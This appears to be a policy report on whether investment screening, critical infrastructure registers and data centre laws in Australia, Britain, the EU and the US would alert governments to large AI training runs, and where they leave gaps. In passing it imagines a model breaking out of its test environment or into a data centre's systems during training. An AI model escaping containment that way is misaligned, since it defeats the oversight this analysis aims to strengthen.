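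Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement for the EU's foreign investment screening regulation in December 2025. Every member state would have to screen investments in a common list of sensitive areas, including AI, semiconductors and some critical digital infrastructure. Governments get more than a year to adapt after the new regulation enters into force, so this requirement could not apply before 2027. The Commission's original proposal, from January 2024, also covered investments that foreigners make through subsidiaries inside the EU. It encouraged but did not require countries to screen new construction.

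The larger benefit may come from governments sharing information. A filing in one country could help another recognise the same investor or expansion plan. But the shared information would be about investors. For example, a review of Nscale, the listed owner of the Sines campus in Portugal, would not by itself show which of Microsoft's cloud customers was training a model there.

### Purchase, construction, lease or cloud contract

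A developer that needs compute can get it in several ways, and the four systems treat them very differently.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a data centre company | Duty to notify at 10% of a national security business; other deals above monetary thresholds | Duty to notify above 25% if the company does specified work | Review if a foreigner gains control; filing mostly voluntary | Depends on national law until the common minimum applies |
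| Building a new site | Duty if the investor starts a national security business or the general land rules apply | No duty; call-in of land or equipment purchases possible | Outside review unless the land is near a sensitive site | Depends on national law |
| Leasing a site | Possible duty for a long lease | No duty; call-in possible | Covered near sensitive sites, or if the lease hands over a whole business | Depends on national law |
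| Renting cloud capacity | Normally no filing | Normally no filing; call-in doubtful | Normally no filing | Normally no filing |

Cloud contracts are the biggest gap in foreign investment review's coverage of AI training. A developer could reserve 50,000 accelerators for three months and train a model without acquiring shares, land or a lease. The provider might have been reviewed thoroughly when it bought the data centre years earlier, but it would have no new transaction to report.

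It is less clear when leases can be reviewed. British law counts the right to use an asset as a form of control over it, so ministers could call in the lease of a data hall for review, and perhaps a contract that reserved particular machines for one customer. Australian law generally treats a lease as an interest in land only if it is likely to run for more than five years. A four-year lease could therefore fall outside the land rules, even though a developer could train dozens of models in that time.

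One example is the Western Downs Digital Park, a campus planned near Dalby in Queensland. According to Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, Zerra DC is developing it with Macquarie Capital and the Dexus-backed company Australian Data Centres. Macquarie and Dexus are Australian. The foreign company of most interest is the tenant, Anthropic, which signed lease papers for the first stage in September 2026 and hopes to begin using it in 2027. Whether such a tenant must notify FIRB depends on factors such as the length and value of its lease, not on whether it plans to train a model.

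Other procedures had already revealed much of what an investment filing would contain. The developer's environmental application listed 1.44 GW of planned IT capacity in four buildings. *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported 2.16 GW, exactly 50% more, which may be the total power including cooling and losses. One 360 MW building with the same equipment as Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half days at 40% utilisation.

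The Australian government also knew something about the intended use, which is the fact a filing is least likely to contain. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) describes Treasury notes on Anthropic's plans to train models in Australia and to obtain 1.4 GW of capacity. Officials learned of those plans in informal talks with the company at least two months before it signed the lease.

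Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026) reported on 30 November that the state had suspended its decision on the campus for 60 business days while it studied the effects on energy, water and local infrastructure. The delay may leave more time to prepare than expected.

### Could a condition require notice of training runs?

Approval conditions still apply after a deal closes, so they could in principle give a government repeated notice of training runs. A treasurer might approve a new AI campus on condition that the investor reports each planned run above 10^26 operations 60 days before it starts. The report could include the developer's name, the expected compute and the dates. Officials would need to be able to lower the threshold later, because any fixed amount of compute goes out of date.

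No known approval contains such a condition, but one could exist because most Australian conditions and American mitigation agreements are confidential. The UK is more open. It must publish a notice of every final order, as *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* explains, but it doesn't have to publish notices of the deals it clears.

Foreign investment reviews can already require reporting on subjects other than training runs. McCullough Robertson's *FIRB Reforms Article Series* (2020) describes conditions that require investors to keep data in a facility with certain certifications, or with a provider on a government-approved list, and to report to FIRB on their compliance. CFIUS offers a closer precedent, because the typical mitigation terms listed in its annual reports to Congress include duties to notify and consult the government before making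 certain business decisions. Such a duty could easily cover a decision to start a large training run, although the existing terms serve other purposes, such as protecting supplies to the government.

The legal basis would be easiest to find in Australia, where the investment law leaves "national interest" undefined and lets the Treasurer decide what would be contrary to it. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a condition has to address a national security risk that arises from the transaction. A lawyer for an American developer could reasonably object that a training run is equally dangerous whoever owns the building. The government would need a more specific argument, for example that the deal gives a foreign company control of model weights in the country and that officials must check the security around them before training begins.

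The condition would also have to bind a company that has the information. This is simple if the investor is the developer. A landlord may not know what its tenant is training, so the government would have to make it write a reporting duty into the lease. If a cloud provider and a reseller sit between the landlord and the developer, their contracts would need similar clauses. The developer could still avoid the duty by training the model at another site, perhaps one whose owner went through review before the government started using the condition.

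Governments can't easily add the condition to old approvals. Australia can impose or change conditions after a deal, but only in exceptional circumstances where a security risk emerges, and with several safeguards, according to the Australian Treasury's *National security* page. A routine wish to know more about training would be unlikely to qualify. Two otherwise identical data centres could therefore have different duties for many years because one was acquired in 2022 and the other in 2027.

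Current policy is also moving away from open-ended conditions. Australia began reviewing the conditions on existing approvals in July 2026, starting with tax, and intends to update or remove those that don't work. *Treasury consults on foreign investment framework reforms* (Talwani, 2026) reported a public consultation on the subject in August. In the United States, President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for mitigation agreements to consist of concrete steps that companies can finish within a set time. A duty to report every large training run for as long as the site operates would not fit that policy, because it has no set end date.

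A condition could still be a worthwhile temporary measure for a handful of very large projects, especially where the developer is the investor. Australia may soon have a more suitable instrument. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* reports that the federal government intends to legislate standards for large data centres in early 2027, including conditions "associated with delivering AI training". The content of those conditions is not yet clear. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, has a chapter on them that covers security and safety as well as local skills and the creative industries.

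The government also announced direct duties for frontier developers in November 2026. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, these include risk assessments, outside evaluation of models and security controls during development. If either law required notice before a large run, the requirement could apply to every later run, even if no one had bought or leased anything since.

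## Would Australia's critical infrastructure register cover AI training sites?

Foreign investment review gives officials information when somebody makes a deal. An asset register should stay current between deals, because companies have to report changes for as long as they own or run a listed asset. Australia keeps such a register under the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (SOCI Act). As the Act stood in June 2026, the register would leave out many sites built to train AI. The government has proposed adding most commercial data centres, which would cover many of those sites. Officials could then see who owns and runs more of them, but the register still wouldn't record training runs.

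### What companies have to register

The Act lists 22 classes of critical infrastructure asset, including ports, hospitals and some data centres. The responsible entity for a data centre is the company that owns or operates it. That company must give the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs "operational information":

- where the asset is and what area it serves
- the names, addresses and home countries of the responsible entity and any other operators
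- the name and citizenship of the responsible entity's chief executive
- the arrangements under which each operator runs the asset or part of it.

Investors file separately. Anyone with a direct interest in the asset must provide "interest and control information". A direct interest is a stake of at least 10%, counting associates' stakes, or a smaller stake that brings influence or control. Investors report the type and size of the stake, what influence it gives them, and whether the people they appoint to the asset's governing body can directly access the asset's networks. They must also name every entity that can influence or control them, and then every entity that can influence those entities. A company that holds 10% of a company that holds 10% of a data centre therefore appears on the register. Lenders whose only interest is security for a loan don't have to file.

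The two lists in the Act thoroughly cover a site's existence and who controls it, but neither includes its capacity, its customers or what they do there. The forms for a 2 MW data centre and a 500 MW campus could be almost identical. The minister can add items to both lists by making rules, without going back to Parliament, so the government could already ask for registered data centres' rated IT load or number of accelerators.

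Owners and operators normally have six months to register after an asset first becomes critical infrastructure. In that time, a developer could complete about 15 training runs of 10^26 operations with 100 MW of Colossus 2's equipment. After registering, a company has 30 days to report any event that makes its information incorrect or incomplete. Starting a training run isn't such an event, because it doesn't change the site's owner, operator or address.

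### Why an uneventful training run produces no incident report

The Act also requires an asset's responsible entity to report cyber incidents. The entity has 12 hours to report an incident that has a significant impact on the asset's availability, such as one that materially disrupts an essential service, and 72 hours to report other incidents that affect the asset or are likely to. Reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, unless the rules name another body.

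A cyber security incident involves unauthorised access to computers or data, or unauthorised changes or interference. A customer who rents accelerators to train a model is normally authorised to use them, and the data centre is working as it should. The operator therefore has no incident to report, regardless of how large the run is or how dangerous the model may turn out to be.

This limit applies to incident duties in any country, because harm triggers them. A developer that trains ten models without an incident never appears in the reports. If thieves copied a model's weights from a data centre covered by the Act, the 72-hour duty would probably apply, since it covers a loss of confidentiality for information stored in the asset. Officials might then learn about the model, but only after a theft that earlier notice could have helped to prevent.

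The harm also has to affect the registered asset. If criminals used a model trained in Sydney to attack a hospital in Perth, the hospital might have to report the attack, but the Sydney data centre's operator would not, because the data centre would be unharmed.

In its 2026 consultation paper, the Department of Home Affairs proposes to update the definition of a cyber incident (Measure 5). An incident could still count if somebody caused it through a software agent or another automated system. The definition would also cover cyber-related harm from an authorised AI system that someone has compromised or manipulated, or that has become "materially uncontrolled". If a model broke into a data centre's own systems during training, the operator would have a clearer duty to report the incident.

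But the department rules out a separate reporting regime for AI incidents. Model errors, routine outages and ordinary software faults would not be reportable just because AI was involved. Measure 5 would therefore help officials learn about some AI accidents, but not about training that proceeded without incident.

### Risk programmes, questions and directions

The responsible entity for many assets must also keep a written risk management programme to identify hazards that could seriously affect the asset and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. For a data centre, these hazards include sabotage and power failures, but the entity doesn't have to assess what a customer's model might do elsewhere.

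The company reports on the programme once a year, within 90 days of the end of the financial year. Australia's financial year ends on 30 June, so officials might not learn of an event in July 2026 until late September 2027. The report covers whether the programme was up to date and any hazard that had a significant impact. Holders of the government's highest hosting certification are exempt from the programme and file a shorter report.

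Officials can learn more by asking directly. Section 37 of the Act lets the secretary demand information or documents from a registered asset's responsible entity, investors or operators if the secretary has reason to believe the material is relevant to a power or duty under the Act. An official considering whether a campus deserved extra protection could reasonably ask which customers depended on it and how much of its capacity each had reserved. If one customer had reserved 50,000 accelerators for three months, that could indicate a coming training run. However, the official would have to know to ask, and the site would already have to be critical infrastructure.

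The power best suited to detecting training applies to an even smaller group. Once the minister declares a critical infrastructure asset to be a "system of national significance", the secretary can issue a notice requiring the company to send ASD reports on the operation of its computers, at regular intervals or whenever a specified kind of event occurs. If the company can't produce the reports, the secretary can make it install software that sends the information to ASD automatically. A notice lasts up to 12 months, and the secretary can issue another when it expires.

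In principle, officials could use a notice to ask for a report each time a single job occupied more than 10,000 accelerators. This would be legally difficult because the information must help them decide whether to use a power under the Act, and they would need to explain why the size of a job mattered to the security of the system.

The Department of Home Affairs proposes to repeal this power (Measure 6) because it has proved difficult to operate, and describes it as an unused route to compliance. The reforms would put many more data centres on the register but remove the only duty in the Act that could be used to get reports on their computers' activity as it happened.

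Ministerial directions are a poor substitute. The minister can order a company to do something, or stop doing it, to reduce a security risk, but only after the government has negotiated in good faith, obtained an adverse security assessment of the company and concluded that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. The company and the state government normally get at least 28 days to comment. These safeguards make sense for removing a dangerous supplier from a power grid, but they would rule out a routine order to report every large training run, because most developers would never receive an adverse assessment.

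### Section 12F depends on the customers

All these duties assume that the Act covers the data centre in the first place. Section 12F defines a "critical data storage or processing asset", and a data centre has to pass several tests to qualify:

1. A company that provides data storage or processing commercially owns or operates the asset.
2. It uses the asset "wholly or primarily" to serve particular customers. These are federal, state and territory governments and their statutory bodies, or the responsible entities for other critical infrastructure.
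3. The service relates to business-critical data.
4. The company knows that it uses the asset in this way.

The second test is the hardest for an AI site to pass. A data centre that rents 30% of its capacity to government departments and 70% to an AI developer would probably fall outside section 12F, even if the government's 30% exceeded the total capacity of many data centres that qualify. The Act doesn't define "primarily", so it is unclear whether to compare revenue, power or floor space.

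The register can cover only part of a campus. An "asset" can be a facility, a system or a single computer, so a hall reserved for the tax office might be on the register while the hall next door, full of AI accelerators, is not.

The foreign investment rules use the same definition of business-critical data, which also covers research about a critical infrastructure asset and plans for managing its risks. *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, a December 2025 submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, argues that this definition suits cloud storage better than AI. An AI data centre may hold little except model weights, which might not count as business-critical data.

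That description fits some sites that only run finished models, but it is less convincing for training sites, because the developer needs its training data close to the accelerators. A large collection of web text almost certainly contains personal information about at least 20,000 people, enough to count as business-critical data. A training site could therefore easily meet the data test and still fail the customer test, so the customer test is more important to change.

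Another weakness of section 12F is that a provider may not know whether its data centre qualifies. The Act tries to solve this by requiring responsible entities for critical infrastructure to tell their commercial providers when a service involves business-critical data. If an entity forgets, its provider may never register.

### A 550 MW campus that might not count

Good Ancestors considers how the law would apply to a campus that OpenAI and the Australian data centre company NEXTDC announced for Sydney in December 2025. The companies planned a A$7 billion, 550 MW site with a large cluster of accelerators. If all 550 MW powered equipment like Colossus 2's, the site could perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days.

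NEXTDC's chief executive described the campus as "nation-building digital infrastructure" that would serve government, finance, defence, research and business. Good Ancestors nevertheless concludes that the campus would probably fall outside the Act, because OpenAI would be developing a general product there. Hospitals and banks might later depend on that product, but they wouldn't be the data centre's main customers. Good Ancestors accepts that the companies might volunteer to comply.

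This seems right for the training halls. The parts of the campus reserved for government or banks could still qualify, and the answer might change if those customers occupied most of the site. But it would be odd for a campus this large to move on or off the register as its mix of tenants changed.

Good Ancestors proposes a new subsection of 12F for data centres that train or operate general-purpose AI models intended for wide use. Parliament could define them by the size of the model, the compute used or the consequences of a failure. The minister could declare the most important sites to be systems of national significance. The charity also wants a way to regulate the models themselves, with duties for their developers, because a data centre operator cannot see or fix most of a model's flaws.

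Its main concern is that Australia will come to depend on AI systems that could fail or be sabotaged. But the proposal would also help give the government early notice of training runs. A company that registered under the new subsection would disclose that its site trained or ran general-purpose models, while one that registers because of its site's size discloses only the size.

The drawback is that a colocation company would need to know what its customers were doing to tell whether the law applied. If the test depended on compute already used, the first large run might finish before the company had to register. A test based on what the site was built or leased to do would work better.

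### Would the register name customers who rent compute?

In one of Good Ancestors' scenarios, a foreign group rents accelerators in a Sydney data centre and trains a model for cyber attacks. The charity says that, because the Act doesn't cover the data centre, the centre doesn't have to register "interest and control information" about customers who rent compute. This implies that a data centre covered by the Act would have to register that information.

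Under the Act's wording, covering the Sydney data centre would put its owners and operators on the register but not the group that was training the model. Interest and control information concerns entities with a direct interest in the asset, which means a legal or equitable interest such as ownership. Someone who pays for computing time has a contract with the provider, which ordinarily gives them no such interest in the building or the machines.

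Some developers might still appear on the register. A lease is a legal interest in land, so a developer that leased a whole building could qualify as a direct interest holder, especially if it could influence major spending on the site. A developer that ran its own computers in a colocation hall might count as an operator of part of the asset. The responsible entity would then have to name the developer and describe the arrangement between them, but it wouldn't have to mention training.

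The government might well be able to order the data centre to shut down the attackers' work, though Good Ancestors also says it couldn't because the site isn't critical infrastructure. In a serious incident, the minister can authorise directions about "critical infrastructure sector assets", a wider group that includes assets related to commercial data processing. The incident must affect at least one critical infrastructure asset, which an attack on a major bank probably would. There are other conditions, including that the data centre must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. Even if the government could stop the attack, it would not have learned beforehand from the register that the model was in training.

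### From customers to megawatts

Good Ancestors wrote its submission for an independent review of the Act, which Jill Slay conducted from November 2025 to January 2026. According to the Department of Home Affairs, she supported further consideration in her report of possible gaps in the Act's coverage, including AI infrastructure, very large cloud providers and assets under construction. The government tabled the report in March 2026 and accepted all six recommendations in principle.

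In Measure 8 of its consultation paper, the department proposes to replace the tests in section 12F. A provider would look at its own facilities, services and certificates to see whether the law covered it, and would no longer have to investigate its customers. There would be four ways to qualify:

| Route | Proposed test | Likely effect on AI training sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | A shared or externally provided data centre with at least 1 MW of rated IT load | Covers nearly every commercial site large enough for a frontier run |
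| Service | A cloud or hosting provider above a certain size in Australia | Could cover providers that own no buildings |
| Certification | The government has certified the facility or service to host its data | Covers some AI sites by coincidence |
| Designation | The minister selects a provider on which government depends | Little use if the site has no government customers |

The facility route would make the most difference. The department drew partly on British plans for third-party data centres for the 1 MW figure, which it calls a starting point. It acknowledges that this is low, since commercial data centres typically run from about 15 MW to well over 100 MW. The NEXTDC campus would easily qualify, whether or not OpenAI was its tenant.

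The service route could be less reliable for AI. The department suggests measuring a provider's size by its Australian revenue, customer numbers, data volume or staff. A cloud provider whose Melbourne cluster serves a single American developer might have few Australian customers or staff. The building would still qualify if it was a shared or externally provided facility, but the cloud provider might not have to register in its own right.

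The department also has to decide when to count the buildings on a campus together. It would treat several buildings as one facility if they operated as an integrated unit, for example with common operation and shared power, cooling or security. Being close together or having the same owner wouldn't be enough. At a 1 MW threshold this hardly matters, because almost any AI building qualifies alone. If the government raised the threshold to 100 MW, an operator with four separate 90 MW buildings might stay below it. For AI, a better test would be whether a fast network lets the accelerators in different buildings work on the same run.

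"Rated IT load" needs a definition. The department asks whether to use the capacity a site was designed for, the equipment installed, the capacity customers have contracted or the capacity in operation. Designed capacity would be the earliest indication of a site's eventual size, while contracted capacity would be a better sign of demand. A company would need the figure to check it against the 1 MW threshold, but would only have to put it on the register if the rules required it.

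### Developers that own their cluster

The facility route would leave out "internal enterprise systems used solely for the owner's own purposes". This exclusion makes sense for a law about outages, because hundreds of other organisations may lose their services if a shared data centre fails, whereas a company that loses its private computers mainly harms itself.

For AI oversight, this exclusion is the most serious gap in the proposal. When a developer owns its cluster, there is no landlord or cloud provider that could tell the government about the cluster, and the register wouldn't cover it either. A developer could build a copy of Colossus in Australia, hundreds of times larger than the 1 MW threshold, and not have to register it if it were used only to train the developer's own models.

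The outcome is less clear if the developer also serves customers from the same site. The developer could hardly claim to use the computers "solely" for its own purposes while selling access to a model that runs on them. The Act treats commercial data processing as a service, so the service route might also apply. But a developer could train at one site and serve customers from another, and the training site might then stay off the register.

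Under the Act, the minister can also add an asset by naming it in the rules, or by declaring it privately if publicity would create a risk. Either way, the asset must be critical to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and must relate to one of the Act's sectors. Because the data sector consists of providing services, a company could argue that a cluster with no outside customers isn't part of that sector.

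The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a developer gets its compute:

| The developer's arrangement | Would Measure 8 cover the site? | Would the register name the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a data centre and uses it only for itself | Probably not | No |
| Leases a whole building | Yes | Possibly, as an investor or operator |
| Puts its own computers in a colocation hall | Yes | Possibly, as an operator |
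| Rents capacity from a cloud provider | Usually | Probably not |
| Buys capacity from a reseller | Usually | Probably not |

The register would probably cover the two best-known plans for frontier AI in Australia, because neither developer would be the sole owner and user of its site. NEXTDC is OpenAI's infrastructure partner in Sydney, and Anthropic plans to lease part of the Western Downs campus in Queensland. A later project might fall outside the register if its developer were the site's sole owner and user, and a developer that wanted privacy would have a reason to arrange this.

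### Suppliers, dependencies and "relevant operators"

Two other proposals would change what the register contains and who appears on it. Under Measure 2, Parliament would set broad categories of information and leave the details to rules. The Department of Home Affairs wants one category to cover the key systems, key suppliers and material dependencies that an asset needs to operate.

A data centre's dependencies could include the power company, the maker of the cooling equipment and perhaps the supplier of the accelerators. If the rules treated a large cluster as a key system, officials might learn how many chips it had. Customers don't fit well as dependencies, because they are the ones who depend on the data centre. The register might reveal more about AI through other industries. A bank that relied on an AI model to detect fraud might have to list the model's provider as a dependency,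 but by then the model would already be in use.

Measure 2 would also let the government set different deadlines for different changes, and would limit the official form to information the rules prescribe. This would be a convenient time to add a category for major customers. Operators could be required to name any customer that reserved more than a certain number of accelerators, and to update the entry within days. A reservation doesn't prove that a customer is about to train a model, but officials would know whom to ask. The department hasn't proposed such a category.

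Measure 17 would create duties for "relevant operators", meaning companies with material practical control over an asset or one of its critical functions. The department mentions outsourced operators, managed service providers, equipment manufacturers and platform administrators. Relevant operators would have to register, cooperate with the responsible entity, notify it of certain matters and avoid seriously compromising the asset.

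A cloud provider that ran every computer in someone else's building would probably count as controlling the asset, which would help officials identify who runs the computers as well as who owns the building. A developer that managed its own cluster in a leased hall might also count. A customer that only submitted jobs over the internet would not, even if those jobs used every computer in the building.

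### What industry objects to

Companies have complained mostly about the burden of the Act. In the Slay review's survey, 55.6% of respondents said the Act overlapped with other rules, and more than half found their obligations unclear. Around 70% of the sentiment recorded in the review was that the framework is complex, confusing or duplicative. These complaints come largely from companies the Act already covers, and Measure 8 would add others that have never dealt with it.

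The Department of Home Affairs accepts much of this. It proposes exemptions where another law achieves the same result, a single set of duties for companies that qualify in more than one way, and time for new entrants to adjust. Some data centres would leave the regime because they were covered only through a customer's notice. The department also concedes that a 1 MW threshold could affect small providers and new entrants, and that a higher one would cover far fewer companies.

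The government could concede this point and lose little visibility into AI training. A 10 MW threshold would exempt the smallest data centres but still cover nearly every site that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days on its own. The threshold would be in the rules, so the minister could lower it without a new Act as chips and algorithms improved. Exempting sites used only by their owners loses much more information than raising the threshold to 10 MW.

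The review also heard the opposite complaint, that enforcement was too weak for companies to take the Act seriously. A company that fails to register faces a maximum of 50 penalty units, the measure Australian law uses for fines. The department wants to raise the maximum for failing to keep a risk programme from 200 units to 500, but would leave the penalty for not registering unchanged. A 50-unit fine would do little to deter a developer that has a multi-billion-dollar site and strongly wants to keep it secret.

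### Expectations, standards and the next set of rules

Submissions on the paper closed on 31 July 2026. The 1 MW threshold will not be final even if Parliament passes the reforms, because the department plans to consult separately on the rules that would contain it.

The government has also published expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers, covering the national interest, security and sustainable development. The Department of Home Affairs says these create no duties under the Act and don't determine whether a site is critical infrastructure. A developer might still describe its training plans to get a faster foreign investment decision, but this would give the government an initial account of the project, not notice of each training run.

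Either the national standards planned for early 2027 or the duties for frontier developers announced in November 2026 could require notice of large training runs, but ministers have not said they will. The duties would better cover a developer that owns its cluster, because they would apply to the company planning the run, whether or not it has outside customers.

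## What will British and European data centre rules tell regulators?

Australia's proposed rules would miss a developer that builds a cluster and keeps it for its own use. Britain is close to passing a law that would cover such a developer, and the European Union already collects annual energy figures from such sites. Neither set of rules requires a data centre to report what its customers are training. In the EU, the AI Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission of very large models, in some cases before training begins. That is the closest any law in force in Britain or the EU comes to a duty to report training, so it is a useful standard for judging the data centre rules.

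### A two-week deadline with two possible starts

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after that condition is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". Which moment applies can determine whether the Commission finds out before training ends.

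Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on 100 MW of Colossus 2's equipment, at 40% utilisation. The run passes the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 30 hours and finishes on the thirteenth day. If the notice period began only when the run passed the threshold, the developer could finish the run and still have more than two days left to send the notice. But the developer already knew the run's approximate size when it reserved the chips. If the period began then, the deadline could fall weeks or months before training starts.

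The Act's preamble favours the earlier start. Recital 112 says that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before a run ends that it will pass the threshold. The Commission went further in its July 2025 guidelines, asking developers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

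A developer that wanted to delay notice could argue that it owed none until release, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. That would make the words "will be met" almost redundant, and the Commission's reading seems better. The exemption is a stronger defence for a model that the developer intends to use only internally. This is a realistic case, as the three unreleased models on Anthropic's chart show.

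Sometimes a developer won't know in advance that a model will pass the threshold. The Act counts compute cumulatively, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A developer might finish a planned pre-training run of 8 × 10^24 operations and only then decide to add 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, which would take the model past the threshold.

The notice under Article 52 must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of its compute. The Commission's guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in this estimate. One of the two methods they allow starts from the number of chips, as does an estimate based on a site's power. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to say where the chips are.

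The Commission therefore learns about training but not necessarily about the data centre. A developer that sells in the EU has to notify the Commission wherever it trains, whether in Texas or Portugal. This duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model that nobody has notified, but first it has to find out that the model exists. Records of large computing sites could help it find such models.

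### Britain gave data centres a status before it gave them duties

Britain has no equivalent of Article 52 in force. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The designation gave them the same standing as water, energy and the emergency services, but didn't oblige any operator to file anything. The UK government's policy paper, also titled *Data centres* and updated in March 2026, acknowledges that the sector still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

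Ministers want to change that mainly because of outages. The policy paper's main example is a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centres serving an NHS trust failed. Most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust spent £1.4 million on technology it hadn't planned to buy. A law written with outages in mind gives regulators good reason to ask who runs a data centre and whether it is secure, but less reason to ask what its computers are calculating.

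Probably only a few British sites matter for frontier training for now. Clark and colleagues put the total capacity of British data centres at about 2 GW, only about twice that of Colossus 2. But the government estimates that Britain will need around 6 GW by 2030, and it has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centres of more than 500 MW. Rules introduced over the next few years would take effect while companies are building many of these sites.

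### Which sites would the Bill cover?

The duties would come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which amends the 2018 Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. The version that ministers introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), covers data centres that serve others if their rated IT load is at least 1 MW, and enterprise data centres if it is at least 10 MW. A data centre counts as enterprise if a company owns or manages it in connection with its own business and its sole purpose is to provide IT services for that business.

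A developer's private training cluster fits this definition well. If the developer also sold access to its models from there, the site would no longer have a sole purpose and the lower threshold would apply. The Bill would cover the developer in either case if the site were large enough.

The enterprise threshold leaves a gap below 10 MW. With Colossus 2's equipment at 40% utilisation, a private 9 MW site could perform 10^25 operations in two weeks and 10^26 in about four and a half months. A developer could therefore use such a site to train a model that it had to report to the Commission, without having to report the site to Ofcom, the communications regulator that would supervise British data centres. The gap will widen as chips improve, though the government says it will be able to adjust the scope of the rules over time.

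Whether a data centre is in scope also depends on how companies measure its load. The Bill defines rated IT load as the maximum electrical power available to the equipment in the data centre. The policy paper describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment during normal operation. A new 40 MW hall with 5 MW of computers in it could have a load of 40 MW under the first definition and 5 MW under the second. If a developer owned the hall for its own use, only the first definition would bring it into scope. The wording of the statute would prevail over the policy paper, so a large site would come into scope before its owner had filled it.

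The Bill allows a group of structures to be treated as a single structure, so three 9 MW buildings on one campus might together count as 27 MW. Its definition doesn't specify how close or connected the buildings must be.

The Bill has separate rules for cloud providers, which apply to those that serve British customers even if they have no establishment in the country, but exempt very small companies. A provider that rents out accelerators in someone else's building would answer to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, while the building's operator would answer to Ofcom. Neither regulator would necessarily know everyone involved, from the landowner to the AI developer.

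Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) that would let Ofcom bring some data centres under the rules whatever their size. It would apply where an incident was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life, taking particular account of the site's customers and its links to essential services. This is a sensible test for outages, but it would do little to find small training sites, because a private 9 MW cluster has no outside customers and few people would notice if it failed.

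### What Ofcom would receive

An operator would have three months from its designation under the new rules to notify Ofcom. The UK government lists what the notice would contain:

- the company's name
- its address and contact details
- its nominated representatives
- any other information Ofcom needs in order to serve documents on it.

The operator would also have to report significant changes to these details. The list doesn't include the chain of ownership, the site's exact power, its accelerators or its customers. It is shorter than the list for the Australian register, which at least traces investors through several layers of companies. Ofcom could infer from a notification that the company runs a data centre above the relevant threshold, but not how far above it.

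Even this information might arrive late, because a large site could complete several frontier runs in three months. The AI Act would require a developer planning those runs to give its first notice within two weeks of knowing their size.

Ministers could add more categories, such as rated IT load or the number and type of accelerators, through secondary legislation, which they can make without a new Act.

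Ofcom's other powers matter more than the initial notice. It could send an operator an information notice, interview staff, and enter and inspect the premises. An inspector in a data hall could see whether it held thousands of accelerators or ordinary web servers. Ofcom could use a well-drafted information notice to ask how much capacity each customer had reserved. It is unclear whether Ofcom could lawfully ask such questions to oversee AI, because the government describes information notices as a way of ensuring compliance with the security duties.

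Ten operators earn 80% of the British industry's revenue and control two thirds of its live capacity, so ten information notices could cover most of the country's commercial data centre capacity. The remaining third could still include the sites of most interest, such as a new company's first AI campus. Under the British Bill, officials would usually have to suspect something and then ask the right company, whereas the AI Act requires the developer to come forward without being asked.

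### Incident reports and ministerial directions

Operators would also have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The notification contains basic facts about the organisation, the service and the incident, and the report adds what the operator knows about the incident's nature, consequences and potential impact. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, receives both at the same time as the regulator.

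An uneventful training run is not an incident in either Britain or Australia, but the British definition is broader. For data centres, it includes near misses and "any other incidents" that could have had a significant impact in the UK. A data centre operator might therefore have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and nearly disrupted a hospital, even if the data centre itself kept running normally. However, the operator would have to know about it, and the developer's staff would probably find out first.

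Baroness Neville-Jones tabled an amendment to remove the duty to report incidents that merely "could have had" an impact. Ministers instead backed changes to the Bill that would broaden the test for reporting, as Howse (2026) reported in September in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs*.

After a serious incident, a data centre operator would have to identify and notify the customers who had probably been harmed. To do this quickly, it would need a current record of which customers depended on which equipment. A company that had never kept such a record would have to start, and Ofcom could then request it.

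The strongest powers belong to ministers. Under Part 4 of the Bill, the Secretary of State could give directions to a regulated company if a threat relating to network and information systems posed a risk to national security. The company would have to put complying with those directions ahead of its other duties under the regime. The Bill also contains powers to gather information, inspect premises and enforce secrecy about a direction.

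A minister might use this power if intelligence suggested that a hostile group had rented accelerators in Slough to build a model for cyber attacks. The direction could require the operator to identify or stop the group's computing jobs. As in Australia, a standing order to report every large training run would be much harder to justify.

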